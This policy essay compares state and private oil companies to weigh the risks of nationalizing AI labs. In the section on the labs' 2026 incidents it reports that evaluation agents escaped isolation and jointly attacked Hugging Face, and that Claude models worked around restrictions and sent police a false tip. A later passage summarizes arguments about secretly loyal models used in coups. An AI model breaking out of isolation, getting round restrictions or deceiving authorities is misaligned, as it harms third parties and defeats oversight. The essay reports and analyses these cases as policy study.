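Private oil companies have disasters too. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. According to *Practicing (State) Capitalism at Petrobras and Rosneft* (Zadorian, 2021), a presidential commission found that a management culture of cutting corners and controlling costs was a major cause. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City had killed 15 people.

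The US government owned no part of BP, but the federal agency that regulated BP's offshore drilling still had a conflict of interest. The Minerals Management Service inspected rigs for safety, but it also sold drilling leases and collected royalties, which gave it a reason to keep oil production going. The Obama administration split the agency into three after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, accepted $4 billion in criminal penalties, and later agreed to a civil settlement of about $20 billion. Its shareholders bore most of that cost, which gave them a strong reason to demand safer drilling. Venezuela owns PDVSA, so the state itself would have borne the cost of similar penalties.

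Norway shows that a state can police its own company. In 2004 it moved safety regulation from the Petroleum Directorate, whose other job was to help the country get the most from its oil fields, to a separate Petroleum Safety Authority (now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority). That November, gas blew out of the seabed beneath Statoil's Snorre A platform with 216 people on board. The crew regained control of the well and nobody died. The new regulator found 28 rule breaches and published its findings, and prosecutors fined Statoil 80 million kroner.

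Snorre A nearly became a catastrophe, so a separate regulator doesn't guarantee safe operation, but it does make a cover-up harder. Although the state was Statoil's majority owner, a different part of the state told the public what the company had done wrong.

### Whether state companies have more accidents

A few disasters can't show which kind of owner is safer, and good comparative data are hard to find. Efficiency studies of oil companies, such as Wolf's, measure output, staffing and profits but not accidents.

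The Christian Science Monitor reports that a Venezuelan think tank compared PDVSA with Pemex, Brazil's Petrobras and Colombia's Ecopetrol and found PDVSA the most dangerous. The think tank's members included former PDVSA employees, who might not be neutral. All four companies were state-controlled, so the comparison is better evidence of how much state companies differ than of how ownership affects safety.

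Even basic figures are hard to compare. PDVSA reported 24 deaths for 2012, half the number killed at Amuay alone, presumably because it left out the soldiers who died there. The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers, an industry body, has reported roughly 0.2 to 0.3 lost-time injuries per million hours worked in recent years, less than Pemex's 0.42. But its members include state companies, and its figures mostly cover exploration and production, while Pemex also runs refineries.

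Coal mining in China gives some evidence that state ownership improves safety. In the 2000s the large state mines had far fewer deaths per tonne than the small township and private mines. But the state mines also had better equipment and more trained engineers, which may explain the whole difference.

### How American regulators treat public facilities

The evidence on pollution is better than the evidence on accidents. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities in the United States that do the same work under the same law. They used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Their regressions controlled for factors such as a facility's size, its past violations, and local income.

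| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules | About 9 percent more common | Yes |
| Serious breach of air rules | About 20 percent more common | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Sanction after an air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
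| Fine after an air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percent less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke air rules in a typical year, so a 9 percent increase means about one more violator per hundred facilities.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to differing incentives. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but the manager of a public one has to ask politicians for the money. Fines also deter public owners less. If a regulator fined a lab $100 million, private shareholders would bear all of it at a private lab, half of it at a lab that was half public, and none of it at a wholly state-owned lab, where the treasury would be paying itself.

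A public body can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, lost in court when it tried to finish a dam that threatened an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

The study provides limited evidence about a federal AI lab. It includes only 15 federal power plants and 49 federal hospitals, because most public facilities in the sample belong to states, cities or counties. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant.

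Another study partly supports the opposite conclusion. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson examined Clean Water Act compliance at 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states from 1997 to 2016. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a summary from IPSR at the University of Kansas, reports that government facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator took action against them, while private ones showed no significant response. City sewage plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke them less often.

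So public managers may respond well when someone enforces the rules, perhaps because a public reprimand hurts their careers even if a fine doesn't. In most of these cases, though, a federal or state agency regulated a city or county, which had no power to rewrite the law. A federal lab would belong to the same government that makes and enforces federal law.

### Why Petrobras and Rosneft invested in safety

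State companies sometimes adopt strict safety rules because outsiders demand them. Zadorian studied Brazil's Petrobras and Russia's Rosneft, which are both majority state-owned and listed on foreign stock exchanges. She counted 70 safety and environmental programs in their reports from 2005 to 2017 and interviewed about two dozen people in the industry.

Petrobras started a new safety program after its P-36 platform sank off Rio de Janeiro in 2001 and 11 workers died. The company had recently lost its monopoly, and the accident strengthened calls to privatize it completely. Petrobras started the program partly to defend state ownership. The company's spending on occupational health and safety rose from 0.04 percent of revenue in 2004 to 0.07 percent in 2015.

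Rosneft responded more to its foreign partners. ExxonMobil requires the state companies it works with to adopt its safety system or a comparable one, and BP, which owned almost a fifth of Rosneft, sent experts to review Rosneft's programs. Rosneft spent 81 times as much on safety in 2017 as in 2004, while its daily oil output a little more than tripled.

Zadorian didn't test whether accidents fell. She notes that a company can make its own safety record look better by giving the most dangerous jobs to contractors, whose injuries appear in someone else's figures. Both companies later began to monitor their contractors as well.

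A nationalized lab could still face some of this outside pressure if it needed partners, customers or insurers. An American national laboratory with one customer and funding from Congress would face much less.

### The labs' incidents in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

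Anthropic had smaller incidents. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, and Fortune reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

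These incidents happened during testing and internal use. A public lab would have to run similar tests, and its agents could escape in the same way. A lab without competitors might have taken more time to check that the agents were isolated, but nothing published so far shows that commercial pressure caused the failures. Ownership would probably affect what happens after an incident more than whether one occurs.

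OpenAI's case drew a response from outside both the company and the federal government when California sued on November 16. The state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

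The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is very little for a company worth $852 billion. The duty to report incidents matters more, because outsiders can't investigate an incident they haven't heard of.

### Which laws would bind a federal lab

Under the US Constitution, states generally can't regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly agrees. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky couldn't make federal facilities get state air-pollution permits, even though Congress had told those facilities to follow state pollution standards. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to a national AI laboratory that ignored SB 53.

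Whether the state laws survive therefore depends heavily on the form of ownership. No court has ruled on a nationalized AI lab, so the answers below are predictions.

| Form | Would state AI laws apply? | Could victims sue the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory with federal staff | Only if Congress agreed | Only within limits set by federal law |
| National laboratory run by a contractor | Probably not to its core work, unless Congress agreed | Often, though the contractor may share some federal protection |
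| Wholly owned federal company | Depends on the law that creates it | Usually, if that law lets people sue it |
| Company with a 50 percent public stake | Yes, unless Congress overrode them | Yes |
| Small stake, or federal controls alone | Yes, unless Congress overrode them | Yes |

A company doesn't gain immunity just because the government owns shares in it. In 1824 the Supreme Court held that when a state becomes a partner in a trading company, it gives up its sovereign privileges in that business. Bernie Sanders's bill would therefore probably leave California free to sue OpenAI.

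A wholly state-owned company can also still be sued. In 2019 the Supreme Court allowed an injured fisherman to sue the TVA over a power line its workers were raising, because Congress had given the company the power to "sue and be sued."

Victims of an accident at a nationalized lab would have a harder time recovering damages than victims of one at a private lab. In 1947 a ship loaded with fertilizer exploded in Texas City, and the disaster killed more than 500 people. The fertilizer came from a federal program that used government-owned plants. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims couldn't recover damages, because federal law protects the government from claims over its policy and planning decisions. Congress voted to compensate them two years later, but it had no obligation to. The same law might protect a government decision to train a dangerous model.

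Secrecy would weaken the remaining checks. After a military plane crashed in Georgia in 1948, three widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court let it keep the report secret. In 2000, a victim's daughter found the declassified report, which described maintenance failures and, according to the families, contained no military secrets. If a federal lab classified its incidents, an evaluator like METR would need the government's permission to investigate them and to publish its findings.

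Federal agencies sometimes act against each other. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a federal plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. The contractor that ran it pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. But the plant had been operating since 1952, and secrecy had helped hide its problems from people living nearby.

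Congress can also give up immunity in advance. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that states couldn't fine federal facilities for past violations of hazardous-waste law, and within months Congress passed a law that let them. A nationalization law could likewise require the lab to obey state AI laws and pay state fines. The fines would still come from federal money, but the lab would have to report its incidents to California and New York officials, who don't work for the federal government.

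### Seven safeguards for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards inside the government, because state law would be a poor fit for a mostly secret project. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has put all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, into one project. She doesn't say whether that would be wise.

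| Safeguard | What it would do | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and can dissent anonymously | Whistleblower law may not cover them |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run for a short time | A spy could abuse the power |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts can block new training runs or uses | The president would choose the members |
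| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | Few people understand both auditing and AI |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track foreign projects and plan for crises | Alarming intelligence could push the project to hurry |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check a treaty on AI | Much of the technology doesn't exist yet |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in research | The limits would slow the work |

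Workers on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord to stop the line when they see a defect. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would give AI lab staff a similar power. A junior researcher could halt a training run through one designated colleague, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The board would decide whether training resumed.

Before each major step, the technical teams would also have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Nuclear engineers similarly show that they expect a reactor design to have a severe core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

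The board is the most important safeguard because it could make a pause last. One of her models for its membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small panel of experts that oversees the nuclear weapons plants. But that board's powers are too weak for her purpose. The Department of Energy must give it access and answer its recommendations, but can refuse to follow them. She wants Congress to give the AI board binding powers, and thinks the closest analogy may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets binding safety rules for reactors.

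Binding powers wouldn't protect the board's members from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. A president who wanted a model sooner could try to replace the experts who were blocking it. Norway's safety regulator is part of the government that owns most of Equinor, so its independence depends on ministers letting it do its job, and on newspapers and opposition parties noticing if they don't. They would be less likely to notice interference in a secret project.

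### Whether one project would end the race

A single national project would remove competition between American labs as a reason to cut corners on safety. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A national project could set the same limits for everyone in the country, but only if the government nationalized every frontier lab. If it took over OpenAI and left Google alone, OpenAI would still have an American competitor.

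Foreign competitors would remain even if the government nationalized the American labs. Suppose two American labs are two months apart and the best Chinese lab is eight months behind the leader. The leading lab can pause for two months before its American competitor catches up. If the government merged the two, the merged project could pause for eight months before China caught up. That is a real gain, but those eight months would have to cover every pause the project took. Pausing three months for each of three models would use up the whole lead.

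The government might also protect the lead better than a company could. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model. But China might respond to an American national project by speeding up its own.

State projects have raced before. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 American intelligence had good evidence that Germany didn't have one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason, and the work continued.

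Britain's nuclear program shows that such a race can make a state-owned facility less safe. In October 1957 a state-owned reactor at Windscale, in northwest England, caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding farmland. The reactor made material for weapons and earned no profit, but engineers had reduced its safety margins to supply the hydrogen bomb program, which was hurrying to finish before an expected test ban. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan then kept the full accident report secret, partly because he wanted nuclear cooperation with the United States.

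Why a project was created would affect how it used its lead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A project with that goal would have trouble justifying an eight-month pause, but one that Congress created after a serious accident might justify it much more easily.

A longer pause would probably need an agreement with China, and each side would want proof that the other had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing the technology to verify this, such as chips that can report how their owners use them, at one of the national laboratories. Sandia, one of these laboratories, already works on ways to verify arms agreements. Its researchers wouldn't need access to the most advanced models, so the government could start that work without owning an AI lab.

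## Political capture, and capture of the state by the company

Politicians in charge of a national AI project might want more from it than safety or a lead over China. In oil, such wishes have often led to political capture, in which politicians use a state company for their own or their party's ends. Mexico's treasury took so much from Pemex that the company had to borrow to invest, and Brazilian parties took bribes through Petrobras's contracts. A state company can also capture the state. Before 1999, the managers of Venezuela's PDVSA knew so much more about oil than their minister did that they largely wrote the country's oil policy.

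### Pemex and the Mexican treasury

A high tax bill doesn't prove capture, since collecting the rent is a main reason for a state to own an oil company. Norway takes 78 percent of oil profits, and Equinor can still invest because it deducts its costs first. For many years Mexico taxed the value of Pemex's oil and limited the costs it could deduct, so the company could owe more than it earned. In 2012 Pemex made about 905 billion pesos before tax and paid the state about 903 billion. Even so, 2012 was one of only three years out of fourteen in which Pemex made a net profit, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University.

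This suited politicians. Levies on oil brought in $65 billion in 2013, about a third of the federal budget, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A president who took less from Pemex would have had to cut spending or ask voters for more tax. Pemex borrowed instead, and by the end of 2018 it owed more than $100 billion, according to *Hidden Giants* (Manley, Mihalyi and Heller, 2019). It also lost expertise. Stojanovski's *The Void of Governance* attributes this partly to the government's exclusive focus on financial returns, but also to the oil workers' union, meddling by several agencies, and constitutional limits on foreign firms.

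Mexico's government later came to depend less on oil, whose share of its revenue fell from 35 percent in 2013 to 19 percent in 2018. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas credits the drop to a reform that raised other taxes. Lower oil prices and falling output also contributed. From 2019 the government cut Pemex's main duty in steps from 65 to 30 percent and began paying money into the company. By IMCO's count, this support had reached 1.88 trillion pesos, or roughly $100 billion, by June 2026.

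| Billion pesos | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 59.9 | 125.0 |
| Oil duty paid to the state | 194.6 | 117.0 |
| Capital received from the state | 396.2 | 100.4 |
| Net loss | 45.2 | 28.0 |
| Investment | 228.7 | 114.2 |

In 2025 the duty was more than three times Pemex's operating profit. Yet IMCO's *Pemex en la mira 4T 2025* (2026) reports that Pemex received more from the state that year than it paid, for the first time since at least 2011. In the first half of 2026 Pemex again paid slightly more than it received. After the duty, it had 8 billion pesos of operating profit to cover 76 billion in net financial costs.

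The government has more control over Pemex's money when it taxes the company and then puts capital back than when it lets the company keep the money. Pemex owes the duty by law, but the government decides how much capital to put back and can direct it to old debts instead of new wells. Investment fell by 38 percent in 2025 and by another 21 percent in the first half of 2026. Pemex produced 1.37 million barrels of crude a day in that half-year, 47 percent less than in the first half of 2011. It also owed its suppliers 374 billion pesos, in effect a loan from them.

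Pemex's debt had fallen to $77.6 billion by September 30. The Rio Times' *Mexico Sees Pemex Debt Under US$70 Billion* (2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum expects it to be under $70 billion for 2026, so it would have to fall by more than $7.6 billion by the end of the year. Taxpayers are paying for much of the reduction. Periódico Zócalo's *Pemex requerirá 57 mil mdd del gobierno para pagar amortizaciones* (2026) reports that Pemex will need $57 billion from the government for debt repayments between 2026 and 2030.

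High oil prices haven't solved the problem either. Pemex lost 10.8 billion pesos in the third quarter of 2026, even though Mexico's export crude sold for $85 a barrel, 39 percent more than a year earlier, according to El Punto Crítico's *Registra Pemex pérdidas por 605 millones de dólares* (2026). In November, Pemex's head, Juan Carlos Carpio, defended such losses as necessary to keep fuel affordable (Gante, *Pemex defiende pérdidas como 'labor social'*, 2026).

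This could happen without theft because Mexicans got lower taxes and cheaper petrol, and presidents, who serve a single six-year term, left the debt to their successors.

### PDVSA's social spending

Hugo Chávez used Venezuela's oil company, PDVSA, more directly. After the 2003 dismissals, a PDVSA board member said that "job No. 1 is fighting poverty," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Left turn*. A skeptical consultant asked whether the company would start distributing food. PDVSA began doing so in 2008 through a new subsidiary called PDVAL. Two years later, investigators found tens of thousands of tonnes of PDVAL's food rotting in shipping containers.

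PDVSA spent $13.3 billion on social programs and development funds in 2006, or 7.3 percent of Venezuela's economic output, according to a 2007 study by Mark Weisbrot and Luis Sandoval, two economists sympathetic to Chávez. Much of this money never passed through the ordinary budget, so the president could direct it with little say from the legislature. Chávez launched many of the programs in 2003 and 2004, when he was facing a recall referendum, which he won with 59 percent of the vote.

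The programs helped people by paying for clinics and literacy classes, and poverty fell sharply during the boom. But PDVSA's debt rose from about $3 billion in 2006 to more than $40 billion in 2013, when oil sold for around $100 a barrel and the company should have been saving. Michael Coppedge, a political scientist, had told the Monitor in 2003 that the government might get more out of PDVSA for a short time, but that the company's capacity to produce would then fall. It did fall, though the worst of the decline came more than a decade later and had other causes too.

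### How the bribes at Petrobras worked

In Brazil, the governing parties' allies took money for themselves. Presidents needed votes from several parties in Congress and let those parties propose directors for Petrobras. Paulo Roberto Costa, who ran the refining division from 2004 to 2012, owed his post to the Progressive Party.

A group of large construction firms that called itself "the club" decided in advance which of them would win each Petrobras contract, and the others bid too high on purpose. Petrobras could accept bids of up to 20 percent above its own cost estimate, so the chosen winner could charge close to that limit. The winner passed on 1 to 3 percent of the contract's value to Petrobras directors and the parties behind them, often through money dealers who wrote invoices for consulting work that nobody did. The investigation got its name, Lava Jato ("car wash"), from a Brasília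 petrol station where one dealer used a business.

The bribes were the smaller part of the damage. If Petrobras estimated that a refinery unit should cost 1 billion reais, the winning bidder could charge 1.2 billion, pay 36 million in bribes at the 3 percent rate, and keep up to 164 million in extra profit. In 2015 Petrobras wrote off 6.2 billion reais (about $2.1 billion), based on 3 percent of some 200 billion reais in contracts. Brazil's federal audit court put the total overcharging at about 29 billion reais.

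Pedro Barusco, a Petrobras manager one level below the directors, agreed to return about $97 million. In 2018 the company paid $2.95 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors in the United States and another $853 million to settle with American and Brazilian authorities. The firms paying the bribes were private, and the largest, Odebrecht, admitted paying $788 million in bribes in twelve countries.

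In 2016 Brazil passed a law that kept ministers and party officials off the boards of state companies and made people who had recently worked on campaigns wait three years before joining one. Petrobras also sold assets and got "back on track," according to The National's *The rise and fall of Mexico's Pemex highlights the dangers*. But in March 2023 a Supreme Court judge suspended part of the law. The full court restored that part in May 2024 and let people appointed in the meantime keep their posts.

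Courts later overturned many of the convictions. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled those of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had been president for much of the period, and found that the judge in the case, Sergio Moro, had been biased. By then Moro had served as justice minister under Lula's rival, Jair Bolsonaro. In 2023 another judge threw out the evidence from Odebrecht's settlement.

The reforms also did little to limit open political pressure. Under Bolsonaro, three Petrobras chiefs lost their jobs in disputes over fuel prices, and Lula replaced another in 2024 after a quarrel over dividends.

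An AI lab's purchases are on a similar scale to Petrobras's. If a nationalized lab spent $50 billion a year on chips and data centers, a 3 percent kickback would come to $1.5 billion, about a tenth of what all campaigns and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections. American auditors and prosecutors would make such a scheme risky, but auditors did not prevent the one at Petrobras.

### When PDVSA ran its ministry

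In 1982 Venezuela's government was short of dollars and took over more than $5 billion that PDVSA had saved abroad for investment. A devaluation a few months later wiped out much of the money's value. PDVSA's managers decided to put future money where the government couldn't reach it.

PDVSA bought shares in refineries in Germany, Sweden and the United States, including half of the American company Citgo in 1986 and the rest in 1990. This made some commercial sense, because Venezuela's heavy oil needs specially equipped refineries. But the Venezuelan treasury couldn't tax the money PDVSA spent on them. PDVSA could also sell oil to its own refineries at a discount, and the ministry, which had few experts, struggled to check whether the price was fair.

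By the mid-1990s PDVSA was effectively making national policy. Luis Giusti, its president from 1994 to 1999, opened the industry to foreign companies and raised output well above Venezuela's OPEC quota. The royalty on some heavy-oil projects dropped from the usual 16.7 percent to 1 percent. President Rafael Caldera and Congress approved the main contracts, but they relied heavily on PDVSA's forecasts.

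Bernard Mommer, who later worked for Chávez's government, calculated that the state received 71 cents of every dollar of PDVSA's gross income in 1981 and only 39 cents in 2000. Some of that drop was legitimate, because the older fields were running down and their replacements cost more. The managers who took over in 2003, who had an obvious reason to criticize their predecessors, claimed that PDVSA had wasted much of the money and that its operating costs were three times those of other large oil companies.

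In Venezuela, political capture led to capture of the state by the company, which then led to political capture again. The government's raid in 1982 pushed PDVSA's managers to hide money. When the oil price fell to about $10 a barrel in 1998, Chávez ran for president on a promise to bring PDVSA under control, and the hidden money later helped him justify taking everything. Norway stopped a similar drift at Statoil by taking away part of its cash flow before it became as strong as PDVSA.

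### How common the conditions for capture are

The Natural Resource Governance Institute collects data on conditions that make capture easier, though nobody counts captured companies. Manley and colleagues found that in 2013, at the height of the oil boom, national oil companies in at least 25 countries collected money equal to 20 percent or more of government revenue. The median company passed on only 17 percent of its gross revenue to the state in 2015. The institute rated 62 percent of the companies in its governance index "weak," "poor" or "failing" on public transparency.

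The 17 percent median is easy to misread, because a company with many refineries has huge sales and thin margins and would pass little of its revenue to the state even under honest managers. In 2025 Pemex paid the state about 13 percent of its sales, which is below the median, even though the oil duty alone was three times its operating profit. Secrecy is a more useful warning sign. In 2013, companies that produced 57 percent of national oil companies' oil and gas didn't publish independently audited accounts.

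The institute's later summaries don't update the 17 or the 62 percent. NRGI's *National Oil Company Database* (2022) reports that transparency had improved but that the state companies of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain still published almost no financial data. Companies that disclosed their payments transferred $377 billion to governments in 2020. Fifteen companies had long-term liabilities above 5 percent of their country's economic output that year, compared with eighteen in 2015, though some heavily indebted companies hadn't reported.

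The newest figures mostly reflect how slowly companies publish their accounts. NRGI's *National Oil Company Database Data Update Summary* (2024) reports that 13 of 71 companies had published some data for the previous year by the end of April 2024. A year later the number was 8, according to the 2025 edition. A few late reports could explain the drop.

Large AI labs would probably score better than national oil companies on published accounts, at least once they list their shares. But an official can't tell from a lab's revenue what its models do. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, note that companies with closed models keep governments from monitoring them. For instance, OpenAI declined to publish the size of GPT-4 or the computing power used to train it. The ministry overseeing PDVSA had the same trouble monitoring refinery prices.

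### What there is to capture in an AI lab

A politician who controls an oil company can get money, jobs and cheap fuel from it. An AI lab offers less money for now, but Singh and Reuel list other ways AI companies can add to a state's power, including propaganda, surveillance and weapons.

More than a billion people use AI, and many ask it about politics. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The center works for a rival government, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. Still, DeepSeek is a private company, and Beijing can influence its answers without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this approach "state steering."

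AI also makes surveillance much cheaper. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. Suppose each of 340 million Americans writes 1,000 words a day in emails and messages, and a small model can read a million words for 15 cents. Reading everything would cost about $51,000 a day, or $19 million a year. Collecting the messages would be harder and, under current law, mostly illegal. But a government that had the messages would no longer need thousands of people willing to read them.

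Military uses are the third prize, and the one that has already caused an open fight.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had put its model Claude into classified government systems on the condition that the military not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to drop the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

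Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

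The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because any lab can influence a model it trains and updates. The government also didn't act as if the models themselves were dangerous to use. According to The Cairo Review, reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

The Pentagon had a serious argument, though. An elected government is responsible for the country's defense, and it is odd for a software supplier to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On this view, Anthropic, rather than the Pentagon, was trying to capture policy, much as PDVSA's managers had. Anthropic could answer that it was only declining to sell something, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, as it did.

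If the state had owned the lab, the dispute might never have become public. Officials could have ordered the change, and an agency generally can't sue its own government for violating its freedom of speech. Under Bernie Sanders's bill, the public directors could vote to drop such conditions, though the bill's commission and the remaining private shareholders might resist. Private ownership gave Anthropic the right to refuse and to sue, but it didn't protect the company from punishment.

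The Cairo Review concludes from this dispute, and from the government's temporary restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, that the struggle is now over authority rather than ownership. Officials restricted Fable 5 over a suspected way around its safeguards, after a reported warning from Amazon's cloud business. Nobody had settled beforehand who could delay a model's release.

### Could control of AI keep a leader in power?

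Every ruler so far has needed other people's help. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down. Martial law ended after about six hours.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader who can use machines to do the work of soldiers, hackers and officials needs fewer people who might refuse. They describe three dangers. A leader could openly demand AI systems that obey him personally. A few insiders could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could then help build successors with the same loyalty. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan,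 persuade and hack better than anyone trying to stop it.

Nationalization would make some abuses easier, since it would put the most capable systems under the executive branch and probably behind classification rules. A single merged project would make abuse easier than several public labs would, because no other lab would have models good enough to detect or resist it.

The political scientist Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil wealth has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, after governments had taken over their oil industries. A ruler with oil income can spend freely without taxing people, which gives them less leverage over the government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect overall, so the point is disputed. If Ross is right, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI might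 also need its citizens less, though oil is indirect evidence for this.

There are good reasons to doubt this. AI can't yet arrest anyone or control a street. A president who wanted to abuse it could buy or commandeer private models, so private ownership may only delay him. American presidents have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 without using them to stay in office. Unlike nuclear weapons, however, a model that reads everyone's messages would be very useful for governing a city.

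Davidson and his coauthors apply the same argument to the heads of AI companies. A chief executive could also train a secretly loyal model, and would have to hide it from fewer people than a president would.

### Capture by founders and investors

Elon Musk's company xAI provides the clearest example of a founder influencing what a model says without any government asking for it. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began responding to unrelated questions by bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. In July users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed the instructions again.

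Investors gained influence over OpenAI gradually. The company began as a nonprofit, then set up a business that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. The board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 had already shown how hard it is for the nonprofit to exercise control when staff and investors object.

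Anthropic tried to protect itself against investors before it listed its shares. According to Fortune's description of the October 26, 2026 filing, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board and may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries the deciding vote on almost everything else.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

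This is a strong defense against shareholders who want faster releases. It is weaker against the founders, since three people could keep the deciding vote over a company worth more than a trillion dollars after giving away most of their stake. The trust is the main check on them. Its trustees own no shares, so they are independent of the stock price, but they also lose no money if they go along with the founders.

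The labs and their backers also try to influence their regulators. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. Meta committed about $65 million to state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safety rules. These sums total about $210 million, roughly a quarter of one percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, so the industry could afford to spend far more.

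The AI industry's groups got little for their money in the November 2026 elections, according to Transformer's analysis, while the pro-safety groups did well. But some of the pro-safety money also came from a lab that might benefit from rules its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has spent more than all these groups. He put more than $250 million into the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then ran a government cost-cutting program for several months in 2025 while he still controlled xAI.

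Voters can remove a president after four years, but they have no vote on who runs Anthropic or xAI. A government can investigate a private lab's founder, as California is doing to OpenAI in court, whereas a president who had captured a national lab would also command most of the investigators. A national lab set up like Amtrak, the passenger railroad, would have to respect its users' freedom of speech, while a private lab can refuse service to people whose views its owner dislikes. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for purposes of free speech because Congress had created it and the president appointed most of its board.

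### Evidence that would show which risk is larger

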